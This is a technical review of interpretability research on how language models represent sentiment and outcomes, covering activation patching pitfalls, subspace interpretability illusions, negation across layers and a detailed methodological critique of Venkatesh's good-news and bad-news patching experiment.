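Outcomes need a term of this kind because whether an outcome is good or bad depends on the product of the verb's polarity and the polarity of the thing it acts on. Suppose the corrupted text is "The complaint from me was rejected" and the clean text is "The complaint against me was accepted". Both are bad news for the speaker. Copying only "against" or only "accepted" into the corrupted text turns the news from bad to good, but copying both leaves it bad. If a model only added up the evidence, the joint effect would equal the sum of the two separate effects.

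In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) work out the more general case in which one patched component feeds the other. They compared patching one component with patching two at once in 185 runs of three models, including GPT-2 small and Qwen3-8B. In 171 of these runs, the mean square of the interaction they predicted was more than ten times as large when both components changed. Effects measured separately can still be a good guide in some circuits. When they changed one attention head in GPT-2 small, the effect of a later head typically changed by less than 3%, though they treat this result as exploratory.

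### Replacing words and adding noise

Some early patching studies made the corrupted run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the important words, rather than by using a second text. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in similar words with the same number of tokens, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower".

Zhang and Nanda used activation patching to look for the layers of GPT-2 XL that recall facts. The peak effect was two to five times as high when they corrupted the prompt with noise as when they replaced words in it.

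Experiments with names suggest a reason. On normal sentences, the heads that copy the right name gave it 58% of their attention. Replacing a name reversed the roles of the two names but preserved this pattern. Adding noise split their attention between the names, at 26% and 21%. Restoring an earlier group of heads recovered the full score after replacement but only about half of it after noise. The noise apparently removed the information about the names and also disrupted how the model handles such sentences.

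Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacement over noise wherever possible, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. With outcome words, noise also removes everything about "rejected", including that it is a verb, so a patch that restores the reply may have restored the grammar as much as the bad news.

Replacement still produces internal states that no real text would, because the patched run combines vectors from two texts. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that patching often produces such states, and that its estimates include interaction effects that grow with the distance between the original and patched vectors. This is a good reason to use pairs of texts that differ as little as possible.

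### Texts of unequal length

If the clean text says "accepted" and the corrupted text says "turned down", every later token is one position later in the corrupted text. Copying vectors by position number then puts one word's vector in a different word's place. An effect could come from this mismatch rather than from the news.

A common remedy is to add filler tokens to the start of the shorter text, as Venkatesh does. This aligns the last tokens, but the outcome words still don't line up if the difference in length comes after them. If the model ignores the filler, the ignored positions differ between the two runs, so copying every position no longer guarantees the clean output. Otherwise, the guarantee holds, but the clean run now uses an odd text that begins with filler.

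The simplest solution is to choose words with the same number of tokens in each model studied. Another is to match positions by role, so that the vector at the end of one outcome phrase replaces the vector at the end of the other. Tanyel and Ayvaz match parts of their sentences this way. Matching by role avoids the worst mismatches, but the copied vector may still reflect a different position in the sentence.

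### Copying a single direction

Researchers who want to know what a vector represents often copy only part of it. If d is a direction of length 1, patching along d gives

h(patched) = h(corrupted) + [d · (h(clean) − h(corrupted))] d

Patching along a direction d replaces only the activation's component along d and leaves everything orthogonal to d at its value from the corrupted run. If patching along a supposed valence direction changes the reply, that does not by itself show that the model uses that direction to represent valence.

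*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this inference can fail. A direction can combine two unrelated parts. One differs between the texts but doesn't affect the output, and the other could affect the output but is the same for both texts. Patching along the combined direction uses the difference in the first part to activate the second.

Their smallest example is a network that turns an input x into the three numbers (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, so the output equals the input. Suppose the corrupted input is 1 and the clean input is 5, which gives the vectors (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the corrupted run along the direction that weights the first two numbers equally gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the clean output without changing the third number, the only one through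 which the input normally affects the output.

In a valence study, the first number might depend on whether the text contains the word "accepted" but have no effect on the reply. The second might be the same for both texts, even though changing it could make the reply warmer. Patching along both would change the reply through a route that the model doesn't use for these sentences.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary. They swapped the order of the names between the two texts and trained directions to make the model choose the wrong name.

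| What they copied at layer 8 | Movement towards the wrong name | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP vector | −8% | 0% |
| A trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual-stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Here, 100% means the model has no preference between the names. Copying the whole MLP vector moved the model slightly away from that point, but copying one direction within the vector moved it almost halfway there. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They consider the residual stream less prone to it, and further experiments supported their interpretation of the direction they found there.

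Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They point out that removing the part of a direction that can't affect the output is an unreliable test. In the three-number network, patching the third number alone gives the clean output of 5, and everyone agrees that this direction is genuine. But removing its inactive part reduces the output to 1.8, so the test would reject it too. Wu and colleagues also argue that a direction that changes only 4.2% of answers is the result of a failed search, not a misleading success. Makelov and colleagues had partly answered this in their original paper by noting that several components often share a task, so one of them can matter without changing the answer by itself.

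The reply weakens the test but doesn't remove the gap between the MLP direction and the whole MLP vector. Wu and colleagues would regard that gap as a fact about the geometry of the vectors. The whole vector is the better guide to how the model handles ordinary text, because patching it transfers everything the clean text produced at that point.

Tanyel and Ayvaz turn this into a general check. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a vector add up to the effect of the whole vector. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In six small models, directions trained to change the output had a significantly larger effect than the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. For the verb in the film review, at layer 10, patching the trained direction moved the verdict 86% as far as changing the whole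 text did, while patching the whole vector moved it only 9% as far.

Directions that weren't trained to change the output did much better. Summed over the sites, the difference of means had 0.88 times the effect of the whole vector. This comparison excludes sentences like the one about John and Mary, where the sentence type doesn't determine the right answer. The result is reassuring about the size of the effects in valence studies that use the difference of means, but the direction still reflects both the outcome words and any outcome. The check can also miss a misleading direction, because the one in the three-number network has exactly the same effect as the whole vector.

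### Directions that respond to relevant and irrelevant context

The idea behind a context swap also works for testing directions. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) kept a statement fixed and changed the text before it. They studied directions that appear to represent whether a statement is true, in versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

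One set of texts describes a picture that the model isn't shown. A premise such as "Four children are playing in some water" precedes a hypothesis such as "The children are wet". The researchers affirmed the premise, declared it incorrect, replaced it with an unrelated premise or random characters, or left it out. A probe then estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true. A second set used school science questions. The researchers trained a logistic probe for Llama 2 7B on texts with affirmed premises, and the table shows its average probabilities for hypotheses that follow from the premise.

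| Premise | Picture descriptions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Affirmed | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Declared incorrect | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The hypothesis has the same words in every row, so a probe that used only those words would give the same probability each time. The rise from about 0.5 to 0.9 must therefore come from the context, as must the fall to 0.10 in both sets when the premise contradicted the hypothesis.

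In the bottom row, declaring the premise incorrect removes the reason to believe the hypothesis, but with the picture descriptions the probability stayed at 0.81. For the science questions, the model might reasonably have relied on its own knowledge that the premise was true, but it has no such knowledge about an unseen picture. The words of the premise seem to have raised the probability even when the premise was declared incorrect.

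Irrelevant text also changed the probes' estimates. Schouten and colleagues divided the size of each change by the size of the change that the affirmed premise caused. For the probes in the table, the typical ratio was 0.52–0.57 for random characters and 0.58–0.72 for unrelated premises. For logistic probes trained without premises, the ratios were around 1, so irrelevant text moved the estimate about as much as the affirmed premise did.

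The researchers also moved the premise's vectors along the truth directions in Llama 2 13B. The probability of the hypothesis, measured with the same directions, changed as expected, but by no more than about ten percentage points. This suggests that the model's representation of the premise influences its representation of the hypothesis. The researchers didn't measure the model's answers, so the experiment doesn't show an effect on what the model would say.

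A context swap for outcomes needs the same kind of control. Besides swapping "against me" for "from me", a researcher could swap a detail that makes no difference to the speaker, such as "rejected on Monday" for "rejected on Friday". If copying vectors between the Monday and Friday sentences changes the score as much as copying them between the "against me" and "from me" sentences, the effect comes from the change in wording, not from the change in outcome.

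## Where in the network words and context are combined

Researchers have followed sentiment through the layers of several models. In outline, a word starts with its own valence, neighbouring words modify it, and the model stores the result at later tokens and draws on it when replying. There is good evidence that models move and store sentiment, but weaker evidence that they work out what a combination of words means rather than passing on the valence of a single word.

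### The sentiment direction

Much of this work goes back to *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* by Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023). They studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and Pythia, a family of small research models. In film reviews of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", they looked for a direction that separates the vectors of positive adjectives from those of negative ones.

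They derived the direction in five ways, including the difference of means and logistic regression. After GPT-2's first layer, the directions from these two methods had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical. The least similar pair of methods had a similarity of 0.73, while a random direction had at most 0.02. The sentiment direction is evidently easy to find, but because it comes from adjectives so early in the network, it may reflect little more than vocabulary.

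Negation is a better test. For 27 examples such as "You never fail" and "Don't doubt it", the researchers compared the negated word's score after layer 1 with its score after layer 10. The scores for "fail" and "doubt" started negative and became positive within a few layers. The score changed sign in 78–100% of the examples, depending on how the researchers derived the direction. "Fail" is an outcome word, so in this case a model's internal score for an outcome word came to reflect the phrase rather than the word alone.

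The network is unlikely to be adding a fixed amount of positive sentiment for every "never" or "don't". That could make "fail" positive, but it would make "like" in "I don't like you" even more positive. The sample text includes both kinds of phrase, and every example changed sign with the logistic-regression direction. Still, this is the easiest kind of context because the "not" is next to the word and simply reverses it, whereas a reader of "The complaint against me was rejected" has to work out whom the complaint would have harmed.

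The direction also affects what models predict, though less on real text. In Pythia 1.4B, patching along a direction trained to change the output reversed the verdict on all the template reviews but only 53.5% of phrases from real reviews. Patching along the difference of means reversed 82% and 17%, respectively. The effect on real reviews was largest near the middle of the network, where Tigges and colleagues speculate that the model forms a more abstract representation of sentiment.

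### Sentiment at commas and names

Tigges and colleagues also gave Pythia 2.8B short stories. In one example, John hates parties and Mark loves them, both are invited to a gala, and the model has to complete "John feels very". The score was the logit for "excited" minus the logit for "nervous".

The attention heads that mattered most attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties" and less to the words before it. To measure the comma's importance, the researchers replaced the information at the comma with information from a story with the opposite preferences. They kept the attention patterns fixed so that the model couldn't compensate by attending to other words.

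| What they copied | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| The whole phrase, including the comma | −75% |
| The words before the comma | −38% |
| The comma alone | −37% |

The comma therefore mattered about as much as all the words before it. Punctuation also became more important with distance. In a version with full stops, copying the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of copying the phrases before them, and 1.15 times the effect after the researchers inserted 22 irrelevant tokens. The heads that read the commas also wrote information to the second "John" and to "feels", where later heads read it.

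The researchers tested Pythia 2.8B on real film reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%, with chance at 50%. Ablating the sentiment direction at every token and layer reduced accuracy to 62%, a loss of 38 of the 50 points above chance (76%). Ablating it only at commas reduced accuracy by 18 points (36% of the accuracy above chance). Ablating random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

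Commas account for nearly half of the direction's effect by this measure, but only about a quarter by logit difference. The logit difference fell by 71% when the researchers ablated the direction everywhere and by 18% when they ablated it only at commas.

As with "today" in the PhD pair, any sentiment at a comma must have come from earlier words through attention. This is strong evidence that the model moves sentiment between words, but not that it infers sentiment, because copying the valence of "hates" to the comma, and from there to the answer, could produce every figure in the table.

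One person in the stories loves parties and the other hates them, so the model has to track which preference belongs to whom, not just count positive and negative words. But it can do that by attaching each verb's valence to a name, so evidence of inference would require sentences in which a word's valence differs from the outcome's. For example, the score at the comma should be positive after "The complaint against me was rejected," and negative after "The complaint from me was rejected,".

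Later work suggests that models store more than sentiment this way. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) found that punctuation and words such as "the" carry a surprising amount of context. Removing them lowered scores on two benchmarks, although some of the drop may have occurred because text without commas or articles is unusual.

However, a high score at a punctuation mark does not by itself show that the model stores information there. About half of the emotion directions in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* matched most strongly on tokens with no conceptual content, often the digit in an anonymised name, as in "NAME_1 was overjoyed". But random directions did so more often, 66% of the time. The ablation and patching results are better evidence because they measure how the model's output changes when its activations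 are altered.

### Separate layers for words and context?

Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, tested whether some layers detect sentiment words and others adjust for context. Hatua patched GPT-2 small one layer at a time (layers 0 to 11) and measured the effect with a final-layer sentiment probe that was 95% accurate on held-out texts.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Swapping a sentiment word has a measurable effect | Held |
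| The word's effect is strongest in layers 0–3 | Held, with a peak at layer 0 |
| The effect is concentrated at the word's own position | Held |
| The early effect is stable across sentences | Held: variability averaged 0.04 in layers 0–3 and 0.36 in later layers |
| Context matters most in layers 4–8 | Failed: no type of context peaked in layers 4–7 |
| Different types of context use different layers | Failed: most relied on layers 9–11 |
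| Context effects are spread across the layers | Failed: layers 8–11 had 46% of the total effect, layers 4–7 had 39% and layers 0–3 had 15% |

Hatua concludes that GPT-2 detects sentiment words early and integrates context late. The results fit the first claim, but patching would give much the same results for any changed word, as the invented four-layer model in the previous section illustrates.

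The second part has a more serious problem. The 8,000 "contextual" pairs include plain word swaps, such as "incredible" for "abysmal", and these peaked at layer 11, as negation and sarcasm did. Similar swaps peaked at layer 0 in the lexical experiment, so we can't infer from the peak layer whether the model is processing a word or its context. The difference may come from which positions Hatua patched. Copying every position in texts of equal length would have given a flat profile. The outcome measure also favours late layers, because a patch at layer 11 directly changes the probe's input.

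Two of the reported results also can't both be true of the same measurements. Seven of the 15 types of context peak in layers 0–2, but 13 of the 15 are said to have layers 9–11 as their three most important. The last hypothesis is stated in two opposite forms, one predicting concentration and the other spread. Even without these problems, results from one small model, measured with a probe instead of the model's own predictions, would be weak evidence about current models.

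*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) also studied GPT-2 small, but traced negation mainly to layers 4–6, where Hatua found no peaks. The researchers used pairs such as "can jump" and "cannot jump". They copied the attention output at the last token from the affirmative run into the negated one and measured the change in the probability of a target word.

The two results may be compatible. Attention in layer 5 could bring the negation to the last token, and later layers could then pass it on. Patching only what attention adds would then have its largest effect at layer 5, while patching a layer's whole output could have its largest effect later. But the evidence for layers 4–6 comes mainly from template sentences. On 360 pairs from an outside benchmark, switching off the eight most influential heads changed the average score only from 0.762 to 0.755, in the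 opposite direction from the change on the templates.

Zhou and colleagues traced the sequence more clearly in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the negated word's vector whether "not" came before it. Attention around layer 14 then moved information about the whole phrase to the last token. Blocking that attention sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while accuracy rose when they blocked attention around layer 17, where the shortcut described earlier operates.

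The researchers also checked which words the attention output favoured. For "not gas" it favoured "solid", and for "not in Asia" it favoured "America". For more than 80% of prompts, another language model judged at least one of the top ten words in some layer between 10 and 18 to be related to the negated phrase. This criterion is lenient because it allows up to 90 words per prompt. "Gas" and "solid" often occur together, so "gas" alone might make the output favour "solid". Applying the same criterion to prompts without "not" would show how much the negation contributes. Together with the blocking experiment, these results are still better evidence of combination than sentiment at a comma, because the information that reaches the last token seems to go beyond the valence of a single word.

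### Context in Claude's later layers

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic developed the story-based method for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Hollowell later applied it to Gemma 2. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, the Anthropic researchers also measured how strongly the emotion directions were active at individual tokens in different layers.

In one experiment, a user who has been married for ten years writes that things have been really "hard" or really "good" lately. The rest of the message, which describes a big anniversary party, is the same in both versions. In the early layers, activation of the "happy" direction differed between the two versions most at "hard" and "good" and hardly at all in the shared ending. In the late layers, the difference continued into the ending and was large at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply.

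Since the ending is the same, the late layers must be using information from earlier in the message. As with the commas, that information could be the meaning of the whole situation or just the valence of "hard" or "good". Word valence is a harder explanation to support when only a number changes. When a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol instead of 1,000 mg, the "terrified" direction became more active in the late layers, although the early layers showed no clear difference at the digit.

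The researchers also compared "feeling" an emotion with "not feeling" it. At the emotion word, activation in the early layers was similar for both versions, but in the late layers it fell almost to zero in the negated version and stayed high in the other. At "now", the last word of the statement, the two versions already differed in the early layers, while at the colon after "Assistant" they differed only in later layers. Even within one prompt, then, the layer where negation appears to take effect depends on which token the researcher examines.

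Another experiment used 16 texts that give two people different emotions and then mention both people again. At a word such as "her", the direction for that person's emotion was weak in the early layers and rose later, while the direction for the other person's emotion stayed low. A running total of emotional words would have activated both directions, so the model must have linked each emotion to the right person. This is a form of contextual integration, but it falls short of inferring an outcome. The text names each person's emotion, so the model only has to retrieve "calm" rather than work out from events that someone is calm.

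Valence measured just before a reply may also reflect the tone of the coming reply instead of the user's situation. On eight prompts where the user's emotion should differ from that of a suitable reply, activation during the reply correlated at 0.87 with activation at the colon after "Assistant" and at 0.59 with activation at the end of the user's message. The "loving" direction also rose at the colon in every case, including when the user was criticising the model. The reply's tone usually depends on what happened to the user, but a single word could also determine it.

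### Different models, different depths

Sofroniew and colleagues describe a progression from the valence of words in early layers to meaning in context in later ones. A replication on two open models suggests that this progression isn't general enough for us to tell the two apart by depth, at least not from the main axis along which the emotion vectors differ. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the analysis on Gemma-4-E4B, which has 42 layers, and Apertus-8B, which has 32. They had each model write a set of stories and tested both models on both sets.

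In Gemma, the correlation between the main axis and human valence ratings peaked early, at 0.79 in layer 13 for one set of stories and 0.83 in layer 16 for the other. For the stories that Apertus wrote, Gemma's correlation fell to near zero by layer 18 and recovered only to about 0.2 in the final layers. In Apertus, by contrast, the correlation was near zero for the first half of the network, passed 0.60 by layer 21 and peaked at 0.72–0.76.

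The correlation is high only if valence is the largest difference among the emotion vectors. If another property, such as formality, became the largest difference, the correlation could collapse even though a probe could still read valence from the same layer. A low correlation therefore doesn't mean that Gemma loses valence information or that Apertus can't represent it in early layers. Something like this probably happens in Gemma, where the overall arrangement of the emotions stayed fairly similar across all layers, even where the correlation collapsed.

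Apertus's low early values are also weak evidence that valence is absent. Its embedding table presumably holds some information about valence, as Gemma 2's does, so the late rise need not come from combining words. The study used only nine stories per emotion, compared with 1,200 in Hollowell's work, so some of the differences between layers could be noise.

Depth also varies within a model family. Hollowell looked for the layer at which the similarities among emotions settle into the pattern found two-thirds of the way through the network. In Gemma 2, this was layer 7 of 26 in the 2B models, layer 9 or 10 of 42 in the 9B models, and layer 23 of 46 in the 27B models. The network's midpoint is therefore well past this layer in the smaller models and at it in the largest. Size may not be the only cause, since Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one and trained the 27B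 model from scratch.

### What depth can show

The results for negation illustrate how much the answer depends on the method.

| Study and model | What the researchers measured | Where negation appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues, GPT-2 small | Sentiment score at the negated word | Between layers 1 and 10 |
| Al Mofael and colleagues, GPT-2 small | Effect of patching attention output at the last token | Layers 4–6 |
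| Hatua, GPT-2 small | Effect of patching each layer on a final-layer probe | Layer 11 |
| Zhou and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Presence of "not" at the negated word | By layer 4 |
| Zhou and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Effect of blocking attention at the last token | Around layer 14 |

Only the embedding table is strictly lexical, because the first layer already contains attention and an MLP. In principle, one layer is enough to work out a simple outcome. Suppose e is +1 for "accepted" and −1 for "rejected", and c is +1 for a complaint from the speaker and −1 for a complaint against the speaker. The outcome for the speaker is e × c, and an MLP can calculate this product with two simple units:

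e × c = max(0, e + c) + max(0, −e − c) − 1

For "The complaint against me was rejected", both e and c are −1, so the result is 0 + 2 − 1 = +1, which is good news. If the speaker made the complaint, c is +1 and the result is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which is bad news. Real models may well need several layers to work out who complained about whom, so this calculation isn't a prediction about layer 1. But it shows that an early effect can involve context, as the effect of "not" at layer 4 of Llama confirms.

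A late effect can equally be lexical, because even a model that responds only to the word "rejected" must move that information to the last token before it can reply.

The layer where an effect appears is more informative when researchers compare a word swap with a context swap in the same model, at the same token and with the same measure. Suppose replacing "from me" with "against me" first changes the vector at "rejected" after layer 6. Any effect at that token before layer 6 can't depend on who made the complaint, so we could fairly call it lexical with respect to that detail. After layer 6 the context is available, but the model may not have combined it with the word.

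Venkatesh proposes that bad news peaks earlier because words like "rejected" need little context. Testing this would require a comparison of this kind, since an earlier peak could mean that the model recognises the word early, that it combines the word with its context early, or that the information reaches the patched position sooner.

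## The accepted and rejected experiment, step by step

Venkatesh's patching experiment has word swaps but no context swaps. In every printed example, the news changes because the words that deliver it change. The main finding is that bad news most affects a model's reply in early layers, and good news in later ones. This difference could come from the news or from the words, depending on how Venkatesh built the prompts, scored the replies and identified the layers where the effect was largest.

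### The prompts

Venkatesh used three instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.2-1B with 16 layers, Qwen2.5-1.5B with 28 and Qwen2.5-3B with 36. Each model received a fixed instruction to answer in one or two sentences, followed by a short message about academia, a career or personal life. Each of the 100 good-news messages was paired with one of 100 bad-news messages, and both messages in a pair had the same neutral baseline. The paper prints one example from each domain.

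| Shared baseline | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| "I just received an email about my PhD program today." | "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today." | "I just got rejected from my dream PhD program today." |
| "My contract renewal came through this week." | "My contract was renewed with a significant pay increase." | "My contract was not renewed and I was let go this week." |
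| "I received my biopsy results from the clinic." | "My biopsy results came back completely benign." | "My biopsy results came back positive and I need further treatment." |

The sentence with the good or bad news is the clean run and the baseline is the corrupted run, so the experiment never puts vectors from "accepted" into the "rejected" sentence, or vice versa. Using the same baseline for both is sensible because it rules out different starting points as the cause of any difference between good and bad news.

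The baselines are not all neutral, though. Most people would take "My contract renewal came through this week" as good news. That baseline leaves little room for a positive shift from the good-news message and more room for a negative shift from the bad-news message. One of the paper's illustrations appears to pair a bad-news message about regaining weight with a baseline about a hiking trail. If so, that item doesn't hold the topic fixed.

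### The score

Venkatesh scored each message by the probabilities that the model gave to certain words as the next token of its output:

score = (average log probability of the positive words) − (average log probability of the negative words)

The positive words were "congratulations", "congrats", "happy", "glad", "wonderful", "amazing", "thrilled", "proud", "fantastic" and "excellent". The negative words were "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry". Each model's list included only the words that its tokenizer encodes as a single token. The gap for a message is its score minus its baseline's score.

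Only "sorry" in the second list is clearly a response to bad news. The others are what someone might say on hearing something dull, so the score mostly contrasts warm replies with flat ones. A model could get a large negative gap by giving "congratulations" a lower probability than it did after the baseline, without making "sorry" any more likely. "Received" also occurs in two of the three baselines above, so a model that tends to repeat the user's words would get scores that are too low on those baselines. This would make the good-news gap look larger and the bad-news gap smaller.

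Venkatesh checked two other sets of words. Both gave average gaps with the same signs, and their rankings of the messages agreed moderately to strongly with the original ranking and with each other (correlations of 0.47–0.87). The size of the bad-news gap depended heavily on the list. In Qwen-3B it was −9.2 with the original words and −20.2 with a list that included "unfortunately" and "sadly". The other alternative list had "failed", "rejected" and "denied" as its negative words, so a model that only echoed the outcome word would do well on it. The check also covered only the gaps, not the peak layers, which are the main result and might shift with different words.

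### The flip test

Before looking inside the models, Venkatesh checked whether their outputs responded to the news, and they did. The average gap was between +2.66 and +6.27 for good news and between −3.39 and −9.45 for bad news. With natural logarithms, a gap of +2.66 means the typical positive word became about 14 times as likely relative to the typical negative word. The gap had the right sign for 79–95% of messages, depending on the model and the kind of news.

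The flip test then measures how often both members of a matched pair have the correct sign, with a positive gap for the good news and a negative gap for the bad news. Venkatesh reports rates of 69%, 80% and 85%, compares them with a chance level of 50%, and uses them as the main evidence against topic detection.

These rates are almost exactly what the sign accuracies predict if a model's mistakes on good news are independent of its mistakes on bad news. In that case, the share of pairs where the model gets both right is the product of the two accuracies, which for Llama is 0.79 × 0.88 = 0.695.

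| Model | Good news right | Bad news right | Product | Reported flip rate | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 79% | 88% | 69.5% | 69% | 67–79% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 92% | 86% | 79.1% | 80% | 78–86% |
| Qwen-3B | 89% | 95% | 84.6% | 85% | 84–89% |

The last column holds whether or not the mistakes are related. Llama got 21 good-news messages and 12 bad-news messages wrong, so between 21 and 33 pairs contain a mistake, and between 67 and 79 flip. For Qwen-3B, the sign accuracies alone confine the flip rate to a five-point range. The test therefore adds almost nothing to the sign accuracies. Unrelated mistakes give the same flip rates, so the test also doesn't show that the two gaps in a pair are anticorrelated, which Venkatesh expects of a model that represents valence.

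The 50% chance level is wrong too. Two independent coin tosses land heads then tails 25% of the time. A pure topic detector does no better. It gives both messages in a pair the same score, so the gaps have the same sign and the flip rate is 0. Suppose we add random noise, so that each message on some topic has a probability p of a positive gap. The chance of a flip is then

p × (1 − p) ≤ 0.25

A 50% rate would be chance only if the two gaps always had opposite signs and a coin toss decided which was positive. Treating 50% as chance makes Venkatesh's evidence look weaker than it is, because the observed rates are further above chance than the paper says. The sign accuracies were already enough to show that topic detection is a poor explanation of these results.

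A word detector easily passes the flip test, because changing "accepted" to "rejected" is exactly the change it responds to. If "accepted" scores +1, "rejected" −1 and every other word 0, then the baseline scores 0, the gaps are +1 and −1, and the PhD pair flips. Venkatesh claims the opposite in *Do LLMs Actually Feel Happy For You?*, a blog post about an earlier run with two models and 50 pairs per condition. The post says that the test is designed to catch keyword detection and that a keyword detector wouldn't flip cleanly. The paper makes only the weaker claim about topic, but it also says that the response is specific to valence and not to "any other confound shared across conditions". The test can't exclude the outcome word as a confound, because that word isn't shared across conditions.

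The flip rates in *Do LLMs Actually Feel Happy For You?* also follow from the sign accuracies, which imply rates of 71.8% and 84.6%. The reported rates are 70% and 84%.

The flip test, as the paper defines it, compares a model's output after the news with its output after the baseline, and it also involves no patching. Venkatesh concludes from this test that the models encode valence as a separable internal variable, but the test provides evidence only about their behaviour.

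### Where the effects peak

Venkatesh patched one layer at a time, copying the residual stream at the layer's input from the news run into the baseline run and recording the change in the score. The peak for a message is the layer with the largest effect. Across the three models, this peak fell at 53–66% of the network's depth for good news and 14–27% for bad news.

The difference is unlikely to be chance. Venkatesh compared the two sets of peaks with a Mann–Whitney test, and the p-values were below one in a billion. The test also measures how much the peaks overlap. It counts how often the good news peaks deeper across all 10,000 possible pairs of one good-news and one bad-news message, with ties counting half. The counts were 7,808, 8,071 and 7,501, so the good news peaks deeper in about 75–81% of pairs. Good-news messages clearly tend to peak deeper, but the peaks overlap too much to mark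 two separate places in the network.

The good-news peaks were also more scattered. If an effect is about equally large in every layer, small fluctuations determine which layer shows the largest effect, and the peak is on average halfway through the network. The good-news figure of 53–66% isn't far from that. At least part of the "mid-to-late" peak could reflect a flat profile rather than a stage at which the models process good news.

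Venkatesh also believes that the response to good news is spread across more layers, but uses a different argument. Across messages, the size of the peak effect correlated with the gap at −0.49 to −0.68 for bad news and at only 0.11 to 0.37 for good news. Venkatesh takes the stronger correlation as a sign that one dominant layer drives the response to bad news. This doesn't follow, because if the peak were always a tenth of the gap, the correlation would be perfect even though no single layer accounted for much. A better measure would compare the peak with the effects at the other layers for the same message.

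The head-level examples in *Do LLMs Actually Feel Happy For You?* point the other way, but they are only two messages in two different models, so they don't settle the question. A few attention heads accounted for most of the effect for one good-news message in Llama, while the effect of one bad-news message in Qwen was spread over many heads.

### What the patching procedure leaves open

In describing the main procedure, Venkatesh doesn't say at which token positions the vectors were copied. As explained earlier, copying every position between aligned texts of equal length gives the same effect at every layer. The peak effect would then equal the gap, and the correlation between them for good news would be 1, not 0.11. So either Venkatesh copied only some positions, or the unequal lengths of the texts greatly disturbed the result.

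An appendix charts the effect by layer and token position for one pair of messages per model, and in these charts the effects tend to concentrate around the outcome phrase. Venkatesh evidently copied one position at a time to make them. If the main analysis used the same method, it must also have used some rule to get one peak layer from many positions, such as taking the largest effect or the average. The choice of rule could decide the result, because any word swap produces an early peak at the position of the changed word.

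It is also unclear whether the "maximum" effect was the largest change in either direction or the largest increase. The difference hardly matters for good news, because the copied vectors should raise the score. But for bad news they should lower it, so the largest increase would occur at the layer where the patch had the least effect.

This example uses an invented model that treats good and bad news as exact mirror images. The information starts at the outcome word. Halfway through the network, it moves to the last token. The table shows where the peaks would appear.

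| Positions copied | Peak is the largest change in either direction | Peak is the largest increase in the score |
|---|---|---|
| All, with aligned texts | No peak | No peak |
| The outcome word | Both early | Good news early, bad news late |
| The last token | Both late | Good news late, bad news early |

Copying only the last token and looking for the largest increase would show a late peak for good news and an early peak for bad news, as in the paper, even though this model handles both in the same layers.

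There are reasons to doubt that this happened. Venkatesh calls the recorded effect a "magnitude", which suggests that decreases counted too, and we would expect the negative correlations for bad news if they did. Copying the last token near the end of the network should also reproduce nearly the whole gap, so the good-news peaks ought to follow the gaps much more closely than they do. None of the simple procedures in the table fits everything in the paper well. The paper doesn't link to its code or the full set of prompts, so readers can't check which procedure was used.

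Some smaller details are also missing. Venkatesh doesn't say whether the messages were put into each model's usual chat format, which determines the last token, or whether the scored words began with a capital letter or a space. Tokenisers often treat "Congratulations" and "congratulations" as different tokens, and a reply is more likely to begin with the first.

Another difficulty is that the filler tokens Venkatesh adds to the shorter text line up the ends of the texts but not always the outcome words. The PhD news and its baseline both have ten words, so they need no filler if each word is one token, but the fourth word is "accepted" in the news and "an" in the baseline. Copying that position from the news into the baseline before the first layer turns the baseline into "I just received accepted email about my PhD program today". A model's response to that sentence could have little to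 do with how it processes normal ones.

In the other two examples, the bad news is longer than the good news (12 words against 9, and 11 against 7), and the baselines have 7 and 8 words. If the full set follows this pattern, bad-news pairs needed more filler and had more mismatched positions, so length could explain part of the difference in depth. Rerunning the comparison on pairs with equal token counts would test this.

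### Items that differ in kind

The three printed examples use different kinds of wording to convey bad news. "Rejected" is a negative outcome word, while "not renewed" negates a positive-sounding one, although that sentence also includes "let go". A detector that treated "positive" as a good word would score the biopsy message as good news, but "I need further treatment" is a cue that the news is bad.

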